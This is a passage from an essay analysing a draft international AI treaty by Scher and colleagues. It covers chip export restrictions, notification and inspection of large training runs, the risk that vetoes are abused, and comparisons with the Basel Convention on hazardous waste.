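Scher and colleagues apply the same idea to chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. The refusal could be effective because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines. It would put much less pressure on the United States than on most other countries, because the United States would be hard to exclude from a market its own companies lead.

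The paper accepts that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. It outlines a gradual approach in which the two governments would first notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits and inspections. On this plan, notification is useful mainly because it builds the trust and technical methods that a limit requires. But the process could stall at the first stage, leaving notification without limits or inspections.

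Rivals could also misuse a standstill. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the American or the Chinese inspectors can refuse to approve a medium-sized run in any member country without having to give a reason. A French company could lose a project because it competes with a Chinese or American one. Any complaint would go to a council made up, at least at first, of the same two governments. A refusal under the Basel Convention does less damage, because the exporter can usually dispose of its waste at home or find another buyer.

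The draft reduces the problem a little by leaving small runs unrestricted and allowing exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Inspectors may not remove data from the site, which makes it harder to use the review to steal a competitor's methods. It would be better to set a short deadline, require reasons for any objection and let the run proceed if nobody objects in time. Independent experts could extend the standstill if they identified a specific danger. These changes would make the treaty less effective against a developer that hides the danger well, but the treaty could copy the Basel rule on fraud and treat an approval based on false information as no approval.

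The last objection is that a training run is harder to reverse than a shipment, at least once the weights are public. Scher and colleagues concede this for models released before their treaty takes effect. They would try to stop people from training those models much further, but not from using them.

A milder form of the same problem arises under the Basel Convention, because burnt waste cannot easily be returned either. The Convention requires proper disposal instead. For AI, the best solution is to apply the standstill before training begins and again before release, while the developer still has the only copies.

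Even if the developer ignores the standstill and publishes the weights, the draft treaty lets the council order a country that breaks the rules to give up AI chips. This is the closest equivalent to taking back the waste, because chips, unlike weights, are physical objects that inspectors can count and nobody can copy. Surrendering them would not recover the published model, but it would make the next unauthorised run harder.
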